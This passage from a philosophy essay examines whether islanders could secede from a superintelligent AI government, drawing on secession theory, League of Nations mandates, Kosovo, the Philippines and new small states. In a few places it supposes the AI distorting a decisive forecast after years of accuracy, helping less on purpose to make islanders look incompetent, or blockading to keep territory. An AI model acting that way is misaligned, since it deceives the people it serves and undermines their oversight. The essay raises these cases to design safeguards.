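Angell and Huseby argue that the need for political capacity would not prevent "hyper-balkanization", Altman and Wellman's term for states breaking up into tiny sovereign pockets. Running schools and hospitals depends more on resources than on a large population or territory, and a polity can buy what it cannot produce.

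In one thought experiment, Jeff Bezos turns one of his American warehouses into a state called Amazonia, with about 100 citizens. He could fly them to the best clinics in the world and bring in private tutors, or they could take online courses from the warehouse. Monaco is a real, wealthy state that covers only 1.95 square kilometres, and nobody doubts that its residents can get good schooling and medical care. A small coastal community could pay for such services by selling oil companies licences to drill offshore.

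Poorer communities could borrow capacity from their neighbours. The village of Baarle includes tiny Belgian enclaves inside the Netherlands, some of which contain even smaller Dutch ones. If an enclave became independent, its residents could cross the border to go to school or see a doctor, provided Belgium and the Netherlands were willing to serve them. The Val d'Aran might make a similar arrangement with Catalonia.

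Small communities could also pool their resources. One might specialise in a branch of medicine and another in a branch of education, and each would serve the others' citizens. Angell and Huseby call these arrangements "political capacity-coalitions" and compare them to the military alliances that small states already form. A community too small to govern alone would have a conditional right to secede, which it could exercise once it joined such a coalition. Angell and Huseby extend the argument to a lone hermit, which brings Wellman's theory very close to Beran's.

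The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the growing number of secession attempts partly to freer trade and a smaller risk of annexation, which have already made small states more feasible. But countries can close their markets again, and the United States could close its border and airspace to Amazonia.

Angell and Huseby reply that existing states also rely on foreign suppliers. They cite a 2012 handbook on managing medicines for the claim that no country makes enough medicine to provide full-scale health care on its own, although the United States and Japan come close. If relying on imports disqualified Amazonia, it would also disqualify many recognised states. They add that if other countries were willing to sell to Amazonia, the United States would probably violate a duty of non-interference by cutting it off, so the resulting incapacity would not count.

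The comparison with existing states is a good answer to anyone who demands self-sufficiency, but it does not show that all forms of reliance are equally good.

### Relying on someone's goodwill

A polity that buys medicine on an open market can support itself, like a student who pays her rent from her wages. She depends on her employer, who could dismiss her, but she has a contract, skills to offer and other employers to try. A polity that lives on gifts is like a student whose uncle pays her rent, who cannot support herself however generous he is.

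Angell and Huseby assume that all outside help is voluntary, and they leave open whether anyone has a duty to provide it. The Baarle enclaves show why this is a problem. If Belgium stopped admitting an enclave's children to its schools, it would be withdrawing a favour, which is not usually an injustice. Angell and Huseby's rule would then give no reason to disregard the result, and the enclave would have lost its capacity through no fault of its own. Altman and Wellman ask whether a population can establish "resilient institutions of governance that reliably protect rights", and school places that a neighbour can cancel at any time are not resilient.

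A better test of capacity is how well a polity would cope with losing any one supplier. Suppose the island keeps six months' worth of insulin. If another supplier could begin deliveries within three months, losing the old one would be expensive, but nobody would die. If finding a replacement took a year, people with diabetes would die, and the island could have governed adequately only while its supplier was willing to keep delivering.

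Coalitions do better on this test than a single donor because their members need each other. For example, a member that turned away the others' heart patients would lose access to their cancer wards. A long contract with a notice period would also help. Many existing countries would struggle to replace particular medicines quickly, so shortages that a competent government could manage should not count as failing the test.

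### Four ways the system could respond

If the system traded normally, the islanders could buy medicines and machines from it as well as from others, and Angell and Huseby would count these purchases as part of the islanders' capacity. The islanders would need something to sell, which could be difficult if the system made nearly everything more cheaply than they did. But they would still have their fishing grounds and seabed, which the system could not manufacture, and it could pay them rent to keep data centres there.

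However, Amazonia's approach does not work for everything a government does. If the islanders hired the system to run their courts and police, they would again be under the government they had just left.

If the system gave aid, the island would be in the same position as a Baarle enclave. Angell and Huseby would say that the island had political capacity and therefore a right to secede. On the stricter test, the answer depends on how long the aid would last and what the islanders did with it. Ten years of free medicine, with the end date fixed in advance, would give them time to train doctors and find other suppliers, but free medicine that the system could stop next month would count for little.

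The most difficult case is one in which the system merely withholds aid. Suppose it refuses to help the islanders but leaves others free to trade with them, and the islanders cannot afford what they need. Whether they have the capacity required for a right to secede then depends on whether the system has a duty to help, which Angell and Huseby leave open. If it has no such duty, its refusal is not unjust, so the islanders lack capacity and have no right to secede. If it does have a duty, its refusal is unjust, and under Angell and Huseby's own rule the resulting incapacity does not count.

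Wellman's theory suggests that there is a duty to help, since it bases the state's own authority on the duty of rescue. Renzo (2008), in *Duties of Samaritanism and Political Obligation*, doubts that this duty can account for everything Wellman values in the relation between a state and its citizens. The doubt matters less here, because a duty to help people simply because they are in need also applies across borders. A superintelligent system could send the islanders the formula for a vaccine with almost no effort.

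This also undermines the argument that the system must keep governing the island to keep its people safe. If Antonio could have rescued Bathsheba by posting her a parcel, he would have had no reason to insist that she stay in his car. The more easily the system can help from a distance, the weaker its case for ruling. However, a duty of rescue covers only emergencies, so it would not oblige the system to keep the island's hospitals as good as they had been. It is also hard to see how anyone could provide a fair trial from a distance.

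The islanders might also already own some of what the system withheld. Angell and Huseby think that a seceding group must leave the remaining polity as well off in resources per person as the group itself will be. They propose this rule to stop rich regions from leaving with more than their share, but a principle of equal shares also protects the people who leave. If the system governed 50 million people and had built up a common reserve of a million vaccine doses, the 400,000 islanders could claim 8,000 of them. If the system refused to hand those over, it would be keeping the islanders' property rather than declining to make a gift.

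On Angell and Huseby's view, the islanders would clearly keep their right to secede if the system blocked their trade with others, for instance by turning back ships. They would have the capacity to govern, and the system would be interfering with their use of it. The blockade could also give them a second right to leave, under Buchanan's remedial theory. The system, which had wronged no one before, would now be depriving 400,000 people of medicine, and that might well be a serious enough wrong to meet the theory's standard.

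Withholding aid and blocking trade are hard to tell apart when there is only one seller. Angell and Huseby's complaint about the closed border holds only if other countries are willing to sell. If AI systems governed every other country and none of them would deal with the island, its people would be as badly off as under a blockade, even though no one was stopping ships. The islanders would then have to base their claim on the duty to help.

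International law permits more economic pressure than Angell and Huseby's theory might suggest. The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* summarises a 1986 judgment on US actions against Nicaragua. The United States had ended economic aid, opposed international loans, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 per cent and, in 1985, declared a total trade embargo. The court did not regard these measures as a breach of the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs, though it found that the embargo violated a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. It also found that the United States broke several customary rules by laying mines in Nicaragua's waters, including one against interrupting peaceful maritime commerce.

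Under customary law, a country may generally refuse to trade, but it may not mine a harbour that other traders use. The islanders would be wise to negotiate a trade treaty before leaving.

It can be hard to tell how much of a country's trouble comes from obstruction. According to Global Issues' *Backing for UN call to end Cuba embargo falls to 20-year low* (2026), the UN General Assembly voted 130 to 17 in October 2026 for an end to the American embargo on Cuba. The vote the year before was 165 to 7. PBS News' *UN condemns U.S. economic embargo of Cuba though more nations sit out* (2026) links the change to a campaign by Washington to influence the vote. Cuba was in a severe energy crisis at the time, which an American fuel embargo had made worse. To judge the Cuban government's capacity by Angell and Huseby's rule, one would have to estimate how bad the crisis would have been without the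 embargo.

The same problem would arise on a blockaded island. If child deaths rose from eight to 40 a year, the system's defenders would blame the new government, and the government would blame the blockade. Hospital records from before the blockade would help settle the argument, as would comparing the deaths that imported medicine could have prevented with those that the island's own staff could have prevented without it.

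Even if the blockade was entirely to blame, a right to secede would not provide the islanders with diabetes medicine. They might have good reason to postpone seceding until they had stored enough medicine or found an ally with ships. Angell and Huseby could accept this without conceding that the blockade had cancelled the right, since they separate having the right from being wise to use it.

### Dependence for goods and for decisions

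Buying AI-made medicine need not defeat the purpose of leaving, though some islanders might feel that it did. A legal dispute from 1931 suggests why. Austria and Germany planned a customs union, but Austria had promised after the First World War not to give up its independence without the consent of the Council of the League of Nations. The Council asked the international court in The Hague whether the plan was compatible with that promise.

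In *Opinion individuelle de M. Anzilotti*, Dionisio Anzilotti, one of the judges, defined an independent state as one not subject to the authority of any other state. He thought that countries' growing practical dependence on each other did not affect their legal independence. He thought the same of treaty restrictions, however burdensome, unless they placed one state under another's legal authority. By this definition, the islanders could buy all their pills from the system and still be independent.

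Anzilotti nevertheless voted against the customs union. According to *The Customs Union Advisory Opinion*, he was in the majority of eight and relied mainly on another clause in Austria's treaty, which required Austria to avoid anything that might compromise its independence, even indirectly. A country can therefore be fully independent while doing something that puts its independence at risk.

The islanders would depend on the system for goods if they needed its medicines, and for decisions if it decided their laws, budgets and verdicts. The International Court of Justice says every state must be free to decide its political, economic, social and cultural system, and its foreign policy. Dependence for goods is compatible with self-government as long as the islanders really make these decisions themselves.

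Legal authority is not enough to show that people govern themselves. An island doctor can test an AI-designed drug on volunteers and see whether they recover, even if nobody understands how the system designed it. A finance minister cannot test a budget this way, because she cannot run the same year twice with two different budgets. If she always signs the budget the system recommends because she has no way of assessing it, the system is deciding the budget, even though the legal authority is hers.

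Islanders who depend on the system for goods can also come to depend on it for decisions. Suppose only the system makes a drug that 2,000 islanders need to stay alive, and it will renew the contract only if the island puts AI advisers back in its ministries. Parliament would be legally free to refuse, but few members would vote to let 2,000 people die. It could refuse if the island had another supplier, or enough stock to last until it found one. The stricter test of capacity therefore protects the islanders' freedom to decide as well as their health.

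Protection raises the same issue. Iceland has no army and relies on its NATO allies for defense, but hardly anyone would say that Icelanders do not govern themselves. Monaco gave up more for its security. Under a 1918 treaty, France undertook to defend it, and Monaco agreed to exercise its sovereign rights in line with French political, military, naval and economic interests. If the system patrolled the seas around the island in return for payment alone, the islanders' position would be like Iceland's, but it would be closer to Monaco's in 1918 if the system also required a say in their foreign policy.

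A superintelligent protector might have reason to ask for more than France did. Some of the worst threats could come from inside the island, such as a person trying to make a dangerous virus, and the system might say it could not guard against them without reading everyone's messages and ordering arrests. The islanders could limit its role to the sea and the air and leave policing on land to human officers, accepting that they would be less safe. If they agreed to the surveillance and arrests instead, the system would again be making some of a government's most important decisions.

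## Who must prove that a people is ready to govern itself

Before the island could leave, someone would have to decide whether its people could run courts, assess a budget and keep patients alive without the system. In past disputes of this kind, the government that already ruled a people usually judged whether they were ready to govern themselves. Most of those disputes concerned colonies, not secession from a just state, but they are the best evidence of how officials apply a test of capacity.

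### Mill's case for tutelage

The classic argument for making a people wait for self-government is in the philosopher John Stuart Mill's 1861 chapter *Of the Government of Dependencies by a Free State*. Mill thought Canada and Australia were ready to govern themselves, and that Britain should let them go if they deliberately wished to leave "after full trial of the best form of union". He thought India was not ready, but that a good despot could teach its people what they lacked. He believed that a country seldom produces such despots itself, but that a more advanced foreign power could supply one after another.

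Mill considered foreign rule legitimate only if it did more than any other government could to help the people advance, and he called rulers who did not even attempt this "selfish usurpers". If the system kept the island's streets safe and its hospitals excellent for 40 years, and patients were happy, but it never taught an islander to do this work, it would probably fail Mill's condition.

In an earlier chapter, included in *Selections from Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill imagined a despot "of superhuman mental activity" who managed all the affairs of "a mentally passive people". The description fits an AI ruler surprisingly well. Mill expected the people's ability to think and act to decline from lack of use. If he was right, a people under such a ruler becomes less ready to govern itself the longer it waits to do so.

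Mill also doubted that foreigners could govern well, because they do not share the feelings of the people they rule, depend on local informants whom they cannot assess, and tend to trust whoever is most servile. They are also accountable to voters at home, whose influence he thought as likely to do harm as good. He wanted a permanent professional body to govern India, like the East India Company, where he had worked for 35 years. His doubt about knowledge might not apply to a superintelligent system, which could know the islanders' habits better than their neighbours did, but the system would still not be accountable to the islanders.

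Critics object that Mill's argument treats whole nations as children. In *Liberalism and Empire* (1999), the political theorist Uday Singh Mehta argued that this comparison let liberals praise freedom while denying it to most of the people Britain ruled. The comparison is also flawed because children come of age on a date their parents do not choose, while Mill set no date for India to govern itself and left its rulers to judge its progress.

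The historian Thomas Macaulay had already mocked the idea that people should be fit for freedom before they get it. In 1825 he compared it to a fool's decision to stay out of the water until he could swim. Yet eight years later he told Parliament that India could not have representative institutions, so he evidently did not apply his argument to everyone.

### The League's test and Iraq

After the First World War, the victors divided up Germany's colonies and much of the Ottoman Empire. Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations described the inhabitants as "not yet able to stand by themselves" in the modern world and entrusted their "tutelage" to "advanced nations". These nations, called mandatories, had to report to the League every year. *The Mandates System* (1945), a League study by its official P. M. Anker, traces the idea behind this arrangement to an earlier colonial doctrine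 that colonies had a potential right to independence, which would take effect once they were mature enough.

In June 1931 the League's Permanent Mandates Commission, the panel that examined the annual reports, proposed a way to decide when that was. According to the League of Nations' *Minutes of the Twentieth Session* (1931), a territory had to have:

- a settled government and an administration able to keep essential services running;
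- the ability to maintain its territorial integrity and political independence;
- the ability to keep the peace throughout its territory;
- enough money for the normal needs of government;
- laws and courts that would give everyone equal and regular justice.

The commission called fitness a question of fact, which observers could settle only by watching a territory carefully for long enough. It also wanted seven guarantees from the new state. One protected racial, linguistic and religious minorities, and another protected religious freedom and the work of missionaries. Most of the others had little to do with whether a people could govern itself. They protected foreigners' legal privileges, existing debts and treaties, and rights that people had acquired under the mandate. If the AI system drew up the test for the island, it could similarly make the safety of its data centres a condition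 of readiness.

Iraq, which Britain governed, was the first territory tested and the only one that the League of Nations released in this way. In its special report to the League's Council, the commission admitted that it had never observed Iraq's administration at first hand. It relied on British reports and explanations, and on petitions that the British had commented on.

The commission accepted British assurances that Iraq met the first and third conditions because it had no information to the contrary. It found that Iraq could not defend itself against a foreign aggressor, but passed it on the second condition because League membership and an alliance with Britain would protect it. It considered Iraq's finances sound but declined to judge the financial system, which was still untested. It thought the laws and courts would be adequate after some improvements.

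The commission also agreed with Britain that Iraq did not have to reach an "ideal standard of administrative efficiency" or compare with the most advanced countries. Iraq therefore had to meet only a fixed minimum. Britain had said that it would bear the moral responsibility if Iraq proved unworthy of confidence, and the commission wrote that it could not have considered ending the mandate without this promise. The commission thus relied on an interested party's promise where it should have relied on observation.

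Some of the people at risk had warned the League. A committee for Iraq's non-Muslim minorities wrote to it, and Kurdish leaders sent eight petitions. The commission's Swiss member, William Rappard, reported on the Kurdish petitions in June 1931. He complained that the commission had no way to investigate impartially and so was "bound to accept the reassuring statements of the mandatory Power". He feared that Kurdish discontent would spread once Britain left and Arab nationalists gained more influence over the government.

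Iraq joined the League of Nations in October 1932. Ten months later, its soldiers killed hundreds of Assyrian Christians, and by some estimates as many as 3,000, in and around the village of Simele. The general who commanded them led a military coup in 1936. Britain invaded in 1941 after another coup. Its troops were still in Iraq in April 1946, when the League's *Resolution on Mandates* (1946) recalled how the League had helped bring Iraq to "complete independence".

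The massacre is strong evidence that Iraq did not meet the last condition. It is much weaker evidence that Britain should have stayed, because British rule had contributed to the danger. Britain had recruited Assyrians into its own local force and used them against other Iraqis, who resented them for it.

The case also shows that a ruler will not always say its subjects are unready. Britain had an interest in Iraq being judged ready, because it wanted to stop paying to govern the country and its treaty of alliance let it keep air bases there.

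### A ban on the test, and its return in Kosovo

In December 1960 the UN General Assembly voted 89 to 0 to adopt Resolution 1514, which 43 African and Asian countries had sponsored. Nine countries abstained, including Britain, France, Belgium, Portugal and the United States. The resolution declares that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence".

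Nobody had found a reliable way to tell a ruler's sincere worry from a pretext, which is a good reason for a flat rule, though a defender of testing could object that the two are different. The resolution also condemns attempts to break up the territory of an existing country, so it would help the islanders only if their island counted as something like a colony rather than a province.

A test of readiness returned in Kosovo, a mainly Albanian province of Serbia. As the Congressional Research Service's *Kosovo and U.S. Policy* recounts, the United Nations took over ultimate political authority there after NATO's 78-day bombing campaign in 1999. The UN mission then announced a policy of "standards before status", under which talks about independence would have to wait until Kosovo met certain standards. UNMIK's *Standards*, a press release from the mission, lists eight fields:

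- democratic institutions;
- the rule of law;
- freedom of movement;
- the return of refugees and the rights of minorities;
- the economy;
- property rights;
- dialogue with Belgrade;
- the Kosovo Protection Corps, a civil emergency force.

Within these fields, officials set 109 goals.

In March 2004 Albanian crowds attacked Serbs and their churches across Kosovo, and 19 people died. The Congressional Research Service (2005) reports that the violence led some people to question the whole policy. That summer Kai Eide, the Norwegian diplomat leading a UN assessment team, advised the UN to replace the long list of standards with a few priorities. In May 2005 the Secretary-General reported to the Security Council that Kosovo had not fully met any of the eight standards (United Nations, 2005). That same month an American official, Nicholas Burns, told Congress that the situation could not last,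 according to another report by the Congressional Research Service (2005).

Eide carried out a second review that year, *A comprehensive review of the situation in Kosovo*, and called progress on the standards uneven. The Security Council nevertheless endorsed talks on Kosovo's status (Congressional Research Service, 2006). In *Kosovo*, Oberg and Mitic (2005), who opposed independence, reasonably called this a paradox, since Kosovo had not met the standards but had moved on to status talks anyway. Kosovo declared independence in February 2008, over Serbia's objections and without the Security Council's approval.

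The policy had two faults that the islanders' judges could repeat. First, the UN mission controlled the police and the courts for most of the period, so when it marked Kosovo down on the rule of law, it was partly judging its own work. Second, the riots appeared to move the process faster than two years of work on the goals had, and abandoning a test after violence gives impatient people a reason to be violent.

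### Which mistake is worse

A judge can mistakenly release a people that cannot govern itself or hold back one that can. Iraq's Assyrians suffered from something like the first mistake. The second is harder to see because nobody can measure what a people would have achieved in the years it was not allowed to try.

The burden of proof settles which mistake a judge will risk. Suppose *p* is the probability that a group can govern. Letting it go wrongly would do harm *F*, and holding it back wrongly would do harm *H*. The expected harm of letting it go is (1 − *p*) × *F*, and the expected harm of holding it back is *p* × *H*. Letting it go is therefore the better choice whenever

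*p* > *F* / (*F* + *H*).

If a failed government would be four times as bad as wrongful rule, the judge should be more than 80 per cent confident that the people is ready before agreeing to self-government. If the two mistakes are equally bad, anything over 50 per cent is enough. Nobody can measure either harm exactly, but the formula shows what people disagree about. Resolution 1514 in effect sets the threshold at zero, while a ruler who demands certainty sets it at 100 per cent.

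Existing law offers models for both sides. A learner driver has to prove that she can drive, because she could kill other people. But under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, courts and doctors must assume that an adult can make her own decisions unless someone proves that she cannot. They may not find her incapable merely because she makes an unwise decision, and before finding her incapable they must take all practicable steps to help her decide.

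An islander who votes to secede even though the hospitals will get worse, and then falls ill, is like the adult who decides badly for herself. Her neighbour who voted to stay, and the neighbour's children, are more like pedestrians, because someone else's decision can hurt them. So neither side should carry the whole burden of proof.

It would be fair to ask the islanders for whatever they can produce before they leave, such as a constitution that protects the outvoted, a list of trained surgeons, and a six-month supply of insulin. They should not have to show a record of successful government, because a people that has never governed cannot have one. Once they have offered a credible plan, the system's defenders should have to show where it would fail. The defenders are better placed to do this because the system holds nearly all the records, and a pro tanto right to secede puts the burden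 on them anyway.

Some of the evidence against the islanders would not count anyway. If the island has no trained judges because the system never let anyone train as one, the system's defenders cannot fairly use the shortage as proof that the islanders can't govern themselves. On Altman and Wellman's view, an obstructive colonial power could not fairly make that argument either. The defenders can still use the shortage as a reason to train some judges first.

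### Who could judge the islanders

The system would probably make the best forecast of what would happen if the islanders seceded. It would also lose the island if they did. Its designers might have built it without the goal of keeping territory, but the islanders could not easily confirm that, and the people who maintain it would have jobs to protect.

A statement against the speaker's interest deserves more trust than one that serves it. If the system had reason to keep the island and still declared the islanders ready, they could be fairly confident in its judgment. But they would need to know whether the system gained from keeping the island. If it found the island expensive, it might approve independence too quickly, as Britain did in Iraq.

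The islanders could score the system's forecasts on matters they can check within months, such as how many trainee nurses will qualify this year or how long human engineers will take to restore power after a planned shutdown. A good score would show skill but not honesty, because a deceptive system could be accurate for ten years and then distort the one forecast that decided the island's future.

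Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. If the system predicted that the hospitals would collapse, doctors might emigrate and patients might book treatment elsewhere, which could cause the collapse. Voters can discount such a forecast unless it is issued as a ruling.

The system could help more by listing the tasks that nobody on the island can do. The islanders could check each item and start training people for it. A list of 40 missing skills is far more useful than an estimated 70 per cent chance of failure, and much harder to fake.

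The islanders could also judge their own readiness. Only they know how much inconvenience they would accept for self-government, and that willingness is part of their capacity. But campaigners for independence will be optimistic, and the majority would be judging a risk that the minority shares. In Iraq, Kurdish leaders did not share the government's confidence. A judge should therefore hear separately from those who expect to lose the vote, especially if they live in one district or depend on one hospital.

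That leaves an outside panel, and such panels have a mixed record. The League's commission had no inspectors, and one of its members, Lord Lugard, had governed Nigeria for Britain. The League's acting secretary-general wrote in the preface to Anker's study that some people thought supervision could be more independent of national control. In Kosovo, the outsiders who judged readiness were also the government. A panel for the island would need its own inspectors, free access to courts and hospitals, and members with nothing to gain. Each side could appoint two members, and those four would choose a fifth, a method often used in commercial arbitration.

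Finding neutral panellists could be difficult. If AI systems governed every other country, a panellist might depend on the same system, or a close copy of it, for her salary and medical care. A second opinion from a rival AI would help only if it did not share the first one's faults, and AIs trained in similar ways may well have similar faults.

But the panel would have an easier job than people trying to supervise a superintelligent ruler whose reasoning they cannot follow. It would assess human courts and hospitals, and a retired judge from another country can watch a trial and tell whether it is fair. The panel should therefore make the final decision, with the system as its best-informed source of evidence.

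### A trial with an end date

If the islanders had never governed, even a good panel would be guessing whether they were ready to. The islanders could settle much of the question by governing for a while, as the Filipinos did under American rule.

The United States took the Philippines from Spain in 1898, and President McKinley soon called their inhabitants "the wards of the nation". In 1916 Congress promised them independence as soon as they had a stable government. An American mission reported in 1921 that they were not ready, and the argument went on for years. In 1934 Congress replaced the open-ended test with a ten-year transition, partly because American farmers wanted protection from Philippine sugar. Once Congress had fixed a date, no official could delay independence by raising the standard. Filipinos wrote a constitution and elected a president who ran domestic affairs, while the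 United States kept control of foreign policy. They became independent on schedule, on 4 July 1946, despite a Japanese invasion and a devastating war.

The island could have a similar transition of perhaps five years. Islanders would take over the courts first, then the police, the budget and the hospitals, while the system stayed on standby. Having the system on standby would make failure less harmful, so islanders could be allowed to try with a lower chance of success. If a failed trial that the system could quickly correct were only half as bad as wrongful rule, then under the formula the trial would be justified once the chance of success passed one in three.

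Some results, including the number of child deaths, would come quickly. A health service with a true average of eight child deaths a year, like the best human-run states, would have 15 or more in fewer than two years out of 100. One with an average of 26, the suggested upper limit, would have 14 or fewer in about one year out of 100. Judges could therefore use a single year's figures to tell an excellent service from a barely acceptable one. Close cases would take longer. Even with five years of figures, judges would be wrong about one time in 25 when trying to tell an average of 22 from an average of 30.

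A trial is much less useful for judging the risk of rare disasters. If the island had a 2 per cent chance of a coup each year, it would still have about a 90 per cent chance of going five years without one. British troops were in Iraq throughout the mandate, and the Simele massacre happened after the mandate ended. The panel could test for some dangers directly, by staging an epidemic drill or by checking whether police officers refuse an unlawful order. It could also ask how the army chooses its generals, which would have been useful to ask in Iraq.

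The system's presence would also distort the results. A surgeon who can call for superintelligent help may attempt operations she could not manage alone, so the panel should count these calls and check whether they become rarer. The system might also help less than it could to make the islanders look incompetent. The panel could specify in advance what help the system must give and treat any shortfall in that help as the system's fault.

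Most importantly, the island should become independent by default on the last day of the transition. If independence required a favourable ruling, anyone who wanted to keep the island could delay it by asking for more evidence, as American officials did before 1934. The system's defenders could ask the panel for more time only by showing that a particular service was below the minimum, and the panel could extend the transition only for that service, once, and for a limited period. If the courts worked but the hospitals did not, the islanders would become independent on the appointed day and pay the system to help run their hospitals for another two years.

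## Evidence on how well people can govern without advanced AI

Every government that protected its people's rights before the 2020s did so without advanced AI. Some used narrow programs, such as the sentencing tool COMPAS, but people wrote the laws, tried the cases and balanced the budgets. People can therefore meet the minimum standard that theorists of secession set. It is less certain that 400,000 islanders could do so in a new state after an AI system had done this work for them for decades.

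### Countries the size of the island

Iceland, Malta and Barbados are close enough to the island in size to be useful comparisons. The figures below are rounded recent estimates. The last column gives each country's score out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties from Freedom House, an American organisation.

| Country | Population | Deaths before age five per 1,000 births | Life expectancy | Freedom House score |
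|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 390,000 | 2 to 3 | 83 | mid-90s |
| Malta | 570,000 | 5 to 6 | 83 | high 80s |
| Barbados | 280,000 | about 11 | 76 | mid-90s |

Iceland does about as well as any country. Malta forbids almost all abortions, so more babies with fatal conditions are born and die soon afterwards, which raises its child mortality. Apart from these deaths, Maltese people live as long as Icelanders.

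Barbados is harder to judge. If the island had Barbados's rate, about 44 of its 4,000 newborns would die before the age of five, well over the 26 that seemed a reasonable limit for an island as rich as Iceland. But a poorer island would deserve a looser limit. Income per head in Barbados is roughly a third of Iceland's, and hardly anyone thinks that Barbadians have lost the right to govern themselves.

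All three countries have failed badly at some part of governing. Iceland's regulators let three banks grow until their assets were roughly ten times the national economy, and all three collapsed within days in October 2008. In Malta, a car bomb killed the journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia in 2017, and a public inquiry later held the state responsible for a climate of impunity. Barbados had about 50 killings in 2024, whereas Iceland, with more people, usually has fewer than five a year.

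Small size may explain some of this. A regulator in Reykjavik may have gone to school with the bankers she supervises, and a small police force has few detectives to spare for a difficult murder. But large countries also had banking crises in 2008, and journalists are murdered there too. Iceland's courts later jailed several of the bankers, which few larger countries managed to do.

These countries also had a long time to practise governing themselves. Iceland's parliament began making laws in 1874, 70 years before the country became a republic. Barbados has had an assembly since 1639, although for most of that time only a small minority could vote for it. Malta had spells of self-government from 1921 and became independent in 1964. The islanders would have no such experience, so new states are a better guide to how they might fare.

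### New states, good and bad

Montenegro, with about 620,000 people, left its union with Serbia in 2006. It already had its own parliament, courts, police and tax office, and it had given up the Yugoslav currency years earlier, so independence changed little about who did the daily work of government. Its child mortality is now about as low as Iceland's, but its political record is weaker. One party held power until 2020, when it lost an election and left office peacefully, and in 2022 police arrested a former head of the supreme court on corruption charges. Freedom House scores the country just under 70 out of 100.

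Timor-Leste began with much less. Indonesia had ruled it for 24 years and filled most senior posts with its own people, who left in 1999 after the Timorese voted for independence. Militias backed by the Indonesian army destroyed most of the buildings. Hansjörg Strohmeyer, a UN lawyer who helped set up new courts, reported that none of the Timorese lawyers available had ever been a judge or a prosecutor. The UN appointed some of them anyway in January 2000. Five years later, all 22 Timorese judges failed an evaluation, and foreign judges replaced them while they trained full time. The first group to finish the training took office in 2007.

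Timor-Leste, then a new state, nearly collapsed in 2006. The government dismissed almost 600 soldiers, the army split, the police force in the capital disintegrated, and about 150,000 people fled their homes. Foreign troops returned and stayed for six years. Yet the country recovered. Deaths before the age of five have fallen from about 100 per 1,000 births around independence to under 50, and in recent years Freedom House has scored it higher than any other country in South-East Asia.

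South Sudan has done far worse. A peace agreement in 2005 gave southerners their own government for six years before a vote on independence, and they left Sudan in July 2011. In December 2013 a civil war began between soldiers loyal to the president, Salva Kiir, and soldiers loyal to Riek Machar, the deputy he had dismissed. Researchers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine estimated in 2018 that the war had caused nearly 400,000 deaths. About one child in ten still dies before the age of five, and Freedom House gives the country a score close to zero.

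South Sudan had six years of self-government before independence, similar to the transition with a fixed end date that would suit the island, but this did not prevent the war. Southerners used the time to set up ministries, while the army remained a collection of militias loyal to their own commanders. A trial period helps only if people use it to fix whatever is most likely to fail.

The islanders would be as healthy and well schooled as Icelanders and would have no rival armies, so a war like South Sudan's seems unlikely. But they would be much more like the Timorese than the Montenegrins in having to fill jobs that someone else had held. This inference rests on three cases that also differed in wealth, violence and how much foreigners helped, but it suggests that the courts are more likely to be a weak point than the ministries, and that a country can appoint judges years before they can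 do the work.

### What independence costs

New states usually grow more slowly than they would have without independence. In *The economics of state fragmentation*, Reynaerts and Vanschoonbeek (2022) studied countries that became independent between 1940 and 2016 and estimated how rich each would have been otherwise. They accounted for each economy's growth before independence, people's reactions in anticipation of it, and differences in its effects between countries. On average, income per head in the tenth year of independence was about 24 per cent lower than it would have been. An earlier version of the study (Reynaerts and Vanschoonbeek, 2016) estimated a long-run loss of around 20 per cent.

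*The economics of state fragmentation* reports that the effect varies widely across countries, with a standard deviation of 25 per cent, as large as the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one new state in six ended up no poorer than it would have been without independence, and another one in six lost about half its income. Some of this spread must come from error in the estimates, because nobody can observe how rich Slovakia would be if Czechoslovakia still existed.

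Many of these countries also left a collapsing empire or abandoned central planning at the same time, and the effects of those shocks are hard to separate from the effects of secession, even with a careful method. A new border and a new currency would do the islanders some harm, as they have done other states, but losing a superintelligent administrator could do much more, and past secessions offer no evidence of how much.

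A country as rich as Iceland that lost 24 per cent of its income would still be about as rich as Britain. Lindsay and Wellman, who require only a fixed minimum of prosperity, would not regard that loss as a reason to stop the islanders from seceding. The loss would matter more for hospitals, because health spending usually falls with national income, and the islanders would be losing income just when they had to pay to train thousands of people.

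### How much people rely on AI now

If every AI system stopped working tomorrow, most governments would face a few months of disruption and then carry on. According to Gallup, the polling company, 32 per cent of American employees used AI at least a few times a week in August 2026, including 16 per cent who used it daily. Another 21 per cent used it only a few times a month or a year, and 47 per cent used it less than that or never. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), frequent users told Gallup that they now spent less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in the mental effort their work took.

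However, adoption is rising quickly. In the second quarter of 2026, 47 per cent of employees said their organisation had integrated AI tools, up from 41 per cent a quarter earlier (Kemp, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*). One in five did not know whether theirs had. This is a reason to distrust surveys of dependence on AI, since people cannot report relying on tools they do not know about.

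People also seem less worried about losing AI and apps at work than in their personal lives. In *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026), 15.3 per cent of respondents expected a significant impact on their work if these tools were unavailable, and 34.1 per cent expected one on their personal lives. The question covered ordinary apps such as navigation, so the results are weak evidence about AI in particular.

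None of the people surveyed live under anything like superintelligent governance. A country that seceded in 2026 would have workers who learned their trades without AI, but the islanders would not have such workers after 40 years of AI rule. The surveys therefore describe the best case, in which a people secedes early.

### Doctors who had AI help and lost it

To find out whether AI has made people worse at something, a researcher has to compare their unaided performance with what it would have been if they had never had AI. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) sets out this comparison formally and calls the evidence so far "nascent". Comparing people only with their own past is weaker, because other things change in the meantime.

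The best-known field study, published in 2025 by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, made the weaker comparison. Doctors at four Polish centres had begun using AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Budzyń's team compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after.

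Critics have raised good objections to the study. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect how many adenomas they were likely to have, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas found per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had lost skill.

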